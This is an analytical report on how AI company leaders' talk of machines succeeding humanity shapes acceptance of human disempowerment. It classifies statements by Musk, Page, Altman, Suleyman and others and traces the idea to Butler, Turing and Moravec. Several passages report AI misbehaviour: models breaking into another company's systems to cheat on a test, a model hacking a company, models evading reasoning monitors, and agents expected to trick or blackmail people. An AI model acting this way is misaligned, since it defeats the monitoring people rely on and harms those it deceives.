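# How AI company leaders' talk of machine successors affects what employees and the public accept

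## What counts as talk of AI succeeding humanity?

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems describe them as a new species, as humanity's descendants, or as whatever comes after humanity. Such descriptions can be used to warn about AI or to welcome it. In 2014 Elon Musk, then the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it unfortunately looked increasingly probable that we are. A boot loader is a small program that runs when a computer starts and whose only job is to start a larger one. *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015) printed Musk's message in Spanish on the blog Microsiervos. *The Silicon Man*, a 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, responds that "being a bootloader is not necessarily bad". It likens humans who build superintelligence to immigrants who left their old cultures behind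 so that their children could live better.

Both remarks are succession talk, meaning public statements that present AI as a species, descendant or successor that may take humanity's place, whether the speaker welcomes, predicts or fears it. The definition includes all three attitudes because a listener may take the same picture of the future from a frightened speaker as from a delighted one. Successionism is the much narrower view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. In the 2026 Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel describes people who think AIs could become our moral superiors and who would hand the world over to them even if humans went extinct. Musk's 2014 message is succession talk but plainly not successionism.

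A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A lab leader is a founder, chief executive or chief scientist of such a company. Musk became a lab leader when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, so he was not yet one when he sent his boot loader message. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, counts because he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. The Arena essayist is not a lab leader, but the essay shows how widely a leader's phrase can spread.

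### Losing control without a takeover

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humans' ability to steer their own future, with or without extinction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen more slowly, without the machine revolt that most people probably picture.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures now serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government that lives on taxes from wages has reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and a ruler who needs soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. Once AI does the work, institutions no longer depend on people in this way, and votes and purchases lose force too. Where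 an institution already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more efficiently than human staff did. The damage also spreads from one institution to the next. For example, a company that has grown rich without workers can spend its money on shaping the law, and a more favourable law makes it richer. People end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and this can happen without any AI system planning it.

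Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that humans hold a shrinking share of influence, though they may live more comfortably than before. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer count on meeting their own needs. Someone might be unconcerned by the first and horrified by the second, so if a question about "losing control" doesn't specify the degree, the answers will mix views about both.

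*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. This is a fair point about likelihood, since a long stall in AI would remove what drives the process. It is a weaker objection to using the scenarios to ask what people would put up with, because people only need to understand the outcome well enough to have an opinion about it.

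"Control" also needs a definition. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely try to give one. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. The paper lists giving up after a first failure as one way of losing control. If that is right, a public that stopped trying to steer AI because it had heard that it could not affect the outcome would already have lost some control, whatever the machines did later.

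### Five kinds of statement

There are at least five kinds of succession talk, which differ in what the speaker says about whether AI will succeed humanity and whether that would be good.

In an endorsement, the speaker calls succession good, or at least acceptable. Someone making a prediction says that succession will happen, without saying whether it would be good or bad. Musk did this in July 2026, when he told *The Economist* that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). Someone giving a warning also makes a prediction, often a conditional one, but judges that the outcome would be bad and usually hopes that somebody will act. A species metaphor compares AI to a kind of living thing to explain what AI is like, and need not imply that AI will displace anyone.

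The fifth kind, the proposal that humans merge with machines so that nobody has to lose, is hard to classify. Arena Magazine calls this the more "crowd-pleasing" vision and connects it with Neuralink, the brain-implant company that Musk founded in 2016. A speaker who proposes a merger can claim that humanity continues while describing a world in which no one we would recognise as human decides anything. Whether such a proposal amounts to disempowerment depends on who makes the decisions afterwards, which speakers often leave vague.

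A statement's vocabulary is a poor guide to its kind, as two pairs of real statements show. In the first pair, Musk's 2014 message is a warning: he thought humanity would probably serve as a boot loader for machine intelligence, and he hoped he was wrong. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that in October 2026 he used the same metaphor but said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He still had concerns about safety, so this is a hedged endorsement, far from a demand that humans step aside.

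The second pair of statements is Suleyman's. In a talk that Bookmate, a reading and audio service, was carrying by May 2024, he offered "a new digital species" as a metaphor to help people understand what the industry was making. By September 2026 he was using the idea of a new species as a warning. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported that he had criticised Anthropic in a personal essay for treating AI like an ethical human, which he thought risked producing technology that nobody could control. According to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026), he said that an AI that set its own goals, earned its own money and owned its own assets would in effect be a new species, and might not have humanity's interests at heart. This is a conditional warning, since Suleyman was arguing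 that companies should not build such an AI.

A count of how often lab leaders use the word "species" would group statements that use it to explain with statements that use it to warn. Many statements also belong to two categories, and it is better to record both than to choose one.

### From a leader's words to other people's conduct

The claim that such talk changes what people accept is partly a claim about norms. A descriptive norm is what people in a group believe others in it think or do. An injunctive norm is what they believe others in it approve or disapprove of. The two can come apart, and Samuel's article contains a neat case. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a gathering of successionists, and Samuel could come only if she quoted no one but the keynote speakers by name. They know the view is taboo, she writes. The taboo is an injunctive norm: the guests expected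 disapproval. Yet Samuel also tells her readers that the view is not a fringe one, and a lab employee who read that might raise her estimate of how many colleagues share it, which is a descriptive norm. (Her estimate might then be too high. People go to meetings to hear views they reject.)

Normalisation happens when a view once thought unacceptable comes to seem ordinary or permissible. A sign of it would be guests at such gatherings no longer asking for anonymity.

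For a lab leader's talk to work in this way, four things have to happen in order. Each could fail on its own.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader speaks | Dated public statements, with enough context to tell an endorsement from a warning | The quotations are second-hand, or nearly all are warnings |
| An audience notices | Staff or members of the public recall the statement and who made it | Hardly anyone outside the field has heard it, or people remember it as meaning something else |
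| The audience's sense of others' beliefs or approval shifts | People who heard the statement give higher estimates of how many others hold or would tolerate the view than similar people who did not | The estimates do not move, or they moved before the leader spoke |
| Conduct or tolerance changes | The people whose estimates rose also object less, or support fewer limits on AI | Behaviour stays the same, or opposition grows |

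What leaders said is on record, but what audiences took from it is less certain, because most people encounter a leader's words through someone else's headline. Eastern Eye reported Suleyman's September warning under the title *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026), which doesn't indicate that he was giving a warning. The accompanying summary described future AI as more like a new form of digital intelligence than like ordinary software. Someone who read only the title and summary would have come away with a species metaphor. Audiences can be influenced only by the message they receive, which may be a different kind of statement from the one the speaker intended.

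To test the third link, researchers have to ask people what they think others believe and would disapprove of, as well as what they believe themselves. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether attitudes changed because of norms or because people found the leaders' arguments persuasive. Persuasion would still be an effect of leaders' talk, but it would not involve norms.

Fewer people remain at each step between hearing a statement and changing what they will tolerate, so the final share can be very small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of the public hears a statement, a fifth of those people revise their sense of what others think, and a quarter of that group change what they will tolerate. The statement has then moved one person in two hundred, too few for a national poll to detect. The share could be much larger inside a lab, where nearly everyone hears what the chief executive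 says and a few hundred people make the decisions. This is one reason to treat employees and the public separately.

The effect should also depend on the kind of statement. An endorsement from an admired leader might weaken the injunctive norm against successionism. A warning should, if anything, strengthen that norm, while still making succession seem more likely. So a study might find that "succession talk" has no average effect because endorsements and warnings have opposite effects that cancel out.

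Even if acceptance of AI succession rises as leaders talk about it more, the talk may not be the cause. Rapid progress in AI could lead leaders to say more about succession and the public to think more about it, without either influencing the other. Leaders might be repeating what their staff or followers already believed. At a lab, there may also be a selection effect, in which the group's average view changes because of who joins and who leaves. If people who dislike the chief executive's vision resign, the remaining staff look more accepting even though nobody has changed their mind. Polls taken before and after a famous interview cannot distinguish between these explanations. An experiment that shows a statement to a random half of its participants can, at least for the third link and part of the fourth, but it measures effects over minutes or weeks, while normalisation presumably takes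 years.

### Expecting is different from accepting

The verb "accept" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Someone can accept *that* humans will lose control, which means believing a forecast, or accept *losing* control, which means consenting to it or at least judging it permissible. A patient can accept that an illness will probably kill her without thinking this is fine.

In 2014 Musk expected the outcome and rejected it. He took much the same position in an interview with *Tablet* magazine on 1 December 2026, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) presents in Chinese. He said that machine intelligence might come to exceed all biological intelligence millions of times over and that humans might be only its boot program, but that he was on the human team and wanted superintelligence to protect people. Others hold the reverse position. The successionists Samuel describes object to labs' efforts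 to align AI with human values, which makes most sense if they want a handover and fear that it may not come.

A poll showing that more people expect AI to end up in charge is not evidence that more people accept it, and may instead reflect alarm. To distinguish expectation from acceptance, researchers would ask respondents how likely the outcome is, then how good or bad it would be, and then whether they would support measures to prevent it. The last question helps detect resignation, since people who think nothing can be done may stop opposing an outcome they still consider terrible, and others can mistake their silence for consent.

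Expecting AI to succeed humanity can turn into accepting it, and the Arena essay openly moves from one to the other. It first argues that there is probably nothing humans can do to ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, then takes that future as given and asks what meaning it could give to human life. The fact that something is coming is no reason to call it good, but people may often reason this way. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that this discomfort favours ideologies which recast humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. His hypothesis about how ideas spread is plausible, but it does not establish how many people move from expecting to accepting, or whether a lab leader's remark makes them do so sooner.

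People's actions alone don't show whether they accept AI succeeding humanity. Elon Musk rejected that outcome, yet he helped found OpenAI, a frontier lab. According to Huxiu, he did so to create a counterweight to Google after quarreling with its co-founder Larry Page over whether AI might escape human control. An engineer's decision to work at such a lab likewise doesn't prove that she accepts human disempowerment.

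It also matters what people are being asked to give up. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that control over others is not always good, slavery being the obvious case, and that some forms of control over AI might not be good either. A person could agree with him, favour giving some AI systems a good deal of freedom, and still insist that humans keep the ability to steer their own future. Researchers who asked her only about "control over AI" would wrongly count her as willing to give up that ability.

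## What have the leaders of AI companies said?

Nine people who founded or run frontier labs have talked about machines replacing humanity, either in public or in private remarks that a listener later wrote down. Most warned against it. The clearest approval comes from Google co-founder Larry Page and is known only from other people's recollections.

### Larry Page, as others remember him

In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who writes about AI, says Page gave the speech on 18 July 2015, at a party that Elon Musk and his then wife held in Napa Valley, California (Tegmark, 2017). Page was Google's chief executive at the time. Tegmark had dinner with Page that evening and, after cocktails, listened to him and Musk argue into the early hours as more guests gathered around them.

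According to Tegmark, Page believed that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". Page thought the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. He worried that fear of AI would delay digital life and that armies would take over the technology. Musk kept asking why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior merely because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

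This is an endorsement, but "natural and desirable" is Tegmark's summary of Page's position, which later writers have treated almost as Page's own words. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, puts the phrase in quotation marks when describing Page's argument. The newsletter Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* lists it among the beliefs that a group of technology billionaires have "shared or validated". The Journal essay also changes the date of the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out.

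Other accounts agree on 2015 but differ about the occasion. Business Insider, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday celebration. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015, so a party three weeks later could well be the same event. In a 1 December 2026 interview translated by Huxiu, Musk also places it at his birthday party in Napa. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk spoke of a 2015 meeting with Page when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Tegmark's date is the best available because he was there and published his account within about two years.

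It is harder to establish what Page said. Musk testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Tegmark's account of the party includes no similar remark and describes Page as an optimist who expects things to go well. Musk's retelling in December 2026 did not include the remark about extinction either. In that version, Musk insisted that the future must contain humans and not only machine consciousness, and Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans.

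The versions may come from different conversations. Musk says that he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and that they discussed the future of AI dozens of times, perhaps a hundred. Still, wanting digital minds to flourish because you think everyone will be fine is different from wanting it even if humans go extinct. Only Musk's testimony attributes the second view to Page.

Musk also had a motive to make Page sound callous. He was asking for more than $150 billion in damages, and he told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. OpenAI's lawyer countered that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Tegmark is the better witness, and he plainly liked Page, but he wasn't neutral either. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety and had received $10 million from Musk that same year.

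Page was talking to friends at a party, so his remarks became public only when other people published them. Few Google employees can have known about them in 2015, let alone changed their minds because of them.

### Elon Musk, from 2014 to 2026

Musk has said more on the subject than any other lab leader, and his statements are the hardest to reconcile. His first boot loader remark, posted on 3 August 2014, was a warning. In 2018 he said on the television programme *Axios on HBO* that people would have to merge with machines to meet the "existential threat" of AI, as Axios' *Elon Musk* reports. He said digital intelligence would obviously exceed biological intelligence by a wide margin. In court in April 2026, he again presented merging as a defence, describing the goal of his brain-implant company Neuralink as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

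On 2 April 2025 Musk returned to the boot loader comparison in a post that Arena Magazine prints together with his 2014 one. In 2014 he hoped that the idea was wrong and called its growing likelihood unfortunate. In 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", a prediction that expressed neither hope nor regret. The Arena essayist reads the later post as a sign that Musk has given up. A couple of missing words in a social media post are weak evidence for that, but a remark from July 2025 gives the reading some support. Hetzner (2025) reported in Fortune that Musk said he would want to be there to see what happens even if AI proved bad for humanity.

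In early 2026, Elon Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected humans to end up as a tiny share of all intelligence. The blogger thezvi annotated the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk thought it would be good for intelligence to continue, ideally with human intelligence included. He also called himself pro-human and said he wanted people to be part of the future. Still, "ideally" is a weak word given that he had fallen out with Larry Page over whether the future must include humans.

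On the witness stand that April, he compared AI to a "very smart child". He said that once the child grows up "you can't control that child", but that you can instil honesty and integrity in it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also told the jury that AI "could kill us all". His testimony doesn't fit a single category, because it combines a warning, a prediction and a picture of AI as humanity's offspring.

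In July 2026 he forecast in an interview that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. Fortune reported that he was also calling for rival labs to review one another's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort. That call suggests he thought something could still be done, even though his forecast sounds final. Two days after recording the interview, he wrote "We are in the Singularity", the name for a point at which machine intelligence overtakes humans and change becomes too fast to predict or control. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test.

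He had earlier treated the idea that humans are a boot loader for AI as a threat, but by 5 October 2026 he was describing it as a possible achievement, IBTimes UK reported. This is the closest he has come to endorsing succession.

Two weeks later he spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson, in an interview broadcast on 20 October and also translated by Huxiu. He said that AI still endangered humanity's existence but that no individual could halt the race, so the choice was between watching and taking part. He did not think humans could feasibly keep control of a superintelligence. He expected it to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without bothering to rule them. He also worried that an AI trained on endless stories of machines destroying humanity might learn that hostility, and he wanted technologists to offer more hopeful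 stories. That gives him a reason to describe a good outcome whether or not he expects one, which makes his restatement earlier in the month weaker evidence of what he believes.

On 1 December, an interviewer asked Musk whether it was a tragedy or a law of nature for humans to be a boot program. Musk replied that humans should not step aside merely because machines would outgrow them. He argued that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans cope well with conditions on Earth and should stay on as a backstop. He most liked the future in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which friendly superintelligent AIs look after people and help them thrive.

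In those novels, machines run nearly everything that matters. Humans are safe, rich and free to do as they please, but they do not steer their civilisation. Musk's best case is therefore a very comfortable form of disempowerment. This makes his record less erratic than it first looks. He has wanted humans to survive since 2014 and still does, but he now insists less that they stay in charge.

### Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI

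Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in "The Merge", a December 2017 essay on his personal blog, that we would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He saw two possibilities. Humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then dwindle into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or they could work out how to merge successfully with it.

Altman thought the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds shape how they feel. It might later involve electrodes in the brain, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He called merging probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. The essay both predicts a merger and proposes it as a way for humans to avoid being replaced, though its language would suit someone who welcomed replacement. Altman left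 open who would make decisions once people and machines had merged.

By October 2025, Sam Altman was more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. He explained why in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. People could lose a good deal of control through such persuasion even if no machine intended it.

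In 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a note called "Built to benefit everyone". It says that AI should help people make better decisions, and TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its headline from it. The note also sets out three aims: building an automated AI researcher, speeding up the economy and giving every person a personal AGI (an AI with broadly human-level abilities). Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

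The note doesn't necessarily mean that Altman has recanted "The Merge." It is about how much work machines should do, while the essay was about who comes after us, and he could believe both. A company can decline to automate everything and still automate the most important decisions. The timing is also a reason for some caution. OpenAI published the note on the day it filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public, and TechRadar's writer suspected that its main purpose might be to make the company look magnanimous. The note is a warning only in the limited sense that it describes a future its authors don't want.

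In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) says that machine intelligence comes from a process quite unlike the one that produced human minds, and argues that nobody can assume it will hold human principles by default. OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning its models write before they answer. It avoids training on that reasoning so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad aims there. Pachocki reports that this safeguard is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

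He expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to work with people "by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". He also expects AI to drive more and more of its own development. He sees the difficulty as doing this in a way that "leaves the future in humanity's hands", and he ends by saying that humans must not be left behind by "an alien intellect exceeding our own". The word "alien" implies a rival from elsewhere rather than a child, and nothing in the essay suggests that its arrival would be a happy succession.

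All this makes "An Alien Mind" a warning, and an unusually risky one for a chief scientist to publish. Pachocki writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denies that racing ahead is right for researchers collectively. Readers may give the warning less weight because he is still building the technology, but he is open about that conflict and treats the outcome as something people can still choose.

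### Mustafa Suleyman's two species

Suleyman introduced his metaphor of AI as a "new digital species" at the TED conference in April 2024. He told the audience not to take it too literally and predicted that people would come to see AIs as companions. He also said that AI is not separate from humanity but is in some sense all of us, since people made it from what people have written and done. As he used it then, the metaphor did not imply that AI would displace people.

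In his September 2026 essay, which Euronews reported on the 17th, Suleyman describes the "silicon species" as a potential rival. The essay is more critical than his talk, but his record suggests a smaller change than a conversion from enthusiast to critic, because he worried about control both before and after he called AI a species. In 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book largely about whether societies can contain powerful technologies, and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November 2025, at Microsoft, he called for a "humanist superintelligence" that would always work in the service of people.

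### Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, treats superintelligence as certain but dismisses the idea that humans will become irrelevant as other people's fantasy. In July 2026 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

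Mark Zuckerberg set out his view in a 6,500-word essay on 10 August, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes some of the essay's sharper passages. Zuckerberg said he could not understand why anyone who thought AI would eliminate most jobs and "much of humanity's relevance" would rush to build it. He also distrusted the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few people should hold it. He proposed delivering superintelligence to everyone and judging each danger by whether it upsets the balance of power.

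Zuckerberg's objection to his rivals has some force, since several of them say the technology might end badly for humanity while they build it as fast as they can. But it is an incomplete answer to succession, because his essay warns about concentrated human power. Spreading AI widely would stop a few people from ruling the rest, but it would not obviously stop billions of people from each handing their decisions to an assistant that decides better than they do.

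Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning on X on 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic employee announced that he had guided the company's model Claude through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He said "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that he wanted technology that gives all humans more agency.

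Wang and Musk start from nearly the same premise, that humans are unlikely to control something vastly smarter than themselves. Musk concludes that he had better take part in building it, while Wang concludes that labs should not follow the path that leads to it. Wang blamed "lazy thinking" in the industry for presenting superintelligence as inevitable. His criticism also seems to apply to his own chief executive, Zuckerberg, who had told newspaper readers four months earlier that the existence of superintelligence was not the question, though Wang did not say so. He said he was proud of the work that he and Zuckerberg had done on safety, and noted that Zuckerberg had asked all labs, including Meta, to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI.

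### Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman and Suleyman signed it, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Musk did not sign it, though two months earlier he had signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

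The sentence is the broadest warning that lab leaders have made together. It is not quite succession talk, because humans could die out without anything taking their place, for example from a virus that someone designed with an AI's help. The signatures show that these leaders thought extinction was possible and bad. They don't show what the leaders think of a future in which humans live on but no longer decide anything.

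Amodei has come closer to that question in his essays, though his answers vary. In "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, he considered how people might make a living once AI could do every job better and more cheaply. He suggested that an economy of AI systems might distribute resources to people according to what the AIs think is worth rewarding, a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He presented this as one of several ideas, all of which might go wrong. Even so, people in this scenario would depend on machines' opinion of them, and Amodei raised the idea while trying to imagine things going well.

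When Amodei writes about danger, he is much firmer about control. In "The Urgency of Interpretability", from April 2025, he called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such powerful and autonomous systems work. In "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, he began his list of risks with AI systems that act on their own against human interests, which he considered a real danger but not a certainty. Later that year he published a plan for responsible development. In it, Giella reports, he described how AI models were outpacing safety measures. Altman publicly agreed with one of his proposals, to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

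Hassabis has said more about control in conversation than in writing. According to a second-hand account in Arena Magazine, he was warning people about AI as early as 2012, when Musk told him that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow the colonists there, and Musk reportedly had no answer. On the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, Hassabis said his two main worries were that people would misuse AI for harm and that humans might not be able to keep control of AI systems as these became more autonomous and powerful.

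### How the statements divide

The table lists only the main kind for each statement, although several could fit two. It uses "warning" where a leader rejects succession without predicting it, because that is the nearest fit.

| Speaker | Date | Wording or gist | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 18 July 2015 | Digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" (Tegmark's summary) | Endorsement, by report |
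| Musk | 3 August 2014 | Hopes humans are not just a "biological boot loader" | Warning |
| Musk | 2018 | Humans must merge with machines | Merger |
| Musk | 2 April 2025 | "It increasingly appears" that humanity is a bootloader | Prediction |
| Musk | July 2026 | Humans will not be in charge in ten years | Prediction |
| Musk | Early October 2026 | Being a bootloader could mean success | Endorsement, hedged |
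| Musk | 20 October 2026 | Human control of superintelligence is not feasible | Prediction |
| Musk | 1 December 2026 | Humans should not bow out | Warning |
| Altman | December 2017 | "The first species ever to design our own descendants" | Merger |
| Altman and Pachocki | 2026 | Automating everything "is not the future we want" | Warning, only just |
| Pachocki | 6 September 2026 | The future should stay "in humanity's hands" | Warning |
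| Suleyman | April 2024 | "A new digital species" | Species metaphor |
| Suleyman | September 2026 | A "silicon species" could rival humans | Warning |
| Zuckerberg | 10 August 2026 | Dangers come down to the "balance of power" | Warning, about concentrated power |
| Wang | 22 November 2026 | No "handover" of society to AI | Warning |
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman | 30 May 2023 | Extinction risk "should be a global priority" | Warning |
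| Amodei | January 2026 | AI acting against human interests heads the list of risks | Warning |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | Can humans keep control of more autonomous AI? | Warning |

Ten of the eighteen statements are warnings, three are predictions, two are merger proposals, two are endorsements and one is a species metaphor. Musk made seven of the eighteen, including all three predictions, so accounts of what "AI leaders" expect based on the most quotable lines mostly reflect his views.

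The results are similar when counted by person instead of by statement. According to witnesses, one of the nine leaders has endorsed succession outright. Musk has endorsed it once, with hedges, and is the only one who states flatly that humans will lose control. In his 2017 essay, Altman predicts succession only if humans fail to merge with machines. Seven of the nine, including Musk, have warned about extinction or a loss of human control. Zuckerberg's warning is about something else.

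Three of the nine leaders have changed what they say. Musk used to dread the loss of human control and now regards it as unavoidable and perhaps tolerable, though he still insists that humans survive. Suleyman has turned a friendly metaphor into a hostile one, though his fears have not obviously changed. Altman wrote about designing our descendants in 2017 and now writes about tools that help people decide, but this may reflect a change of topic more than a change of view. There are too few accounts of Page's view to tell whether it has changed.

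The quality of the evidence varies with the kind of statement. Pachocki, Amodei, Suleyman and Zuckerberg gave their warnings in essays, where they had room to include reasons and conditions. Many of the statements that sound most accepting of succession come from posts of a sentence or two and from interviews in which Musk was speaking off the cuff. This report uses Chinese translations of two of those interviews, which are reliable for the gist but not for his exact words. Page's endorsement is hearsay. None of the nine has published a reasoned case for letting AI replace humanity, and the best-known advocates of that view, such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton, do not run frontier labs.

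That absence could mean that lab leaders don't hold the view, or that those who do keep it to themselves. The Wall Street Journal essay quotes Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, as saying that few people in AI believe humans should get out of the way, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". He gave no names. If he is right, the published statements understate how many leaders approve of succession. But a view that leaders share only privately can influence only the people they tell, and most employees and nearly all of the public have heard the warnings instead.

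## Where did this way of speaking come from?

Lab leaders inherited most of their images of machine successors from earlier writers and computer scientists. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, wrote in 1863 that people were "creating our own successors". By the 1990s, several well-known American computer scientists were affectionately calling intelligent machines humanity's children.

### From a satire to a radio talk

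Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius" on 13 June 1863, as a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier. Butler wrote that machines had descended from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, and that their usefulness to people shaped them as natural selection shapes living things. The pocket watch, he said, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. Because machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, he expected them to become the superior race in time. He thought they would also be morally superior to us, because they would feel no greed or jealousy.

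Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought we would probably be better off that way, since the machines would need us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. But he abruptly called for "war to the death" against every machine. If people found this impossible, he added, that would prove they were already enslaved and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

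It is hard to know how serious Butler was in this letter, which contains a prediction, a mock endorsement and a warning. He probably meant none of them entirely seriously, and he also claimed that our use of meat has, on balance, made the lower animals happier. In July 1865 he wrote to the same newspaper again, this time describing machines as extensions of the human body that change how people evolve. Within about two years, a colonial newspaper had thus published both of the futures that Sam Altman would later set out in "The Merge", replacement and merger. Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines.

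Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, took Butler's idea more seriously. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he supposed that people could build thinking machines and asked what would follow. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, Turing said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He neither welcomed nor lamented this prospect. He expected resistance from intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

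### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described machine successors as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been usurped by its "own artificial progeny", and he insisted that this was not oblivion. He argued that human culture already evolves outside our genes, in libraries and computers, but still needs people to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", because culture will no longer need people.

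Moravec got his dates by estimating how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he began with the retina, whose million output fibres each carry about ten results a second. A computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise. That gave ten trillion instructions a second, about a million times what a typical desktop computer could then do. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he calculated that a personal computer would reach that speed in forty years.

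Moravec endorsed successionism without hedging, although his arithmetic gave him no reason to be pleased about the result. In his preview of *Robot*, the 1998 sequel, he called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability" and conceded that they could fairly quickly "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it alarmed others because he thought of the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He wrote that humans should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

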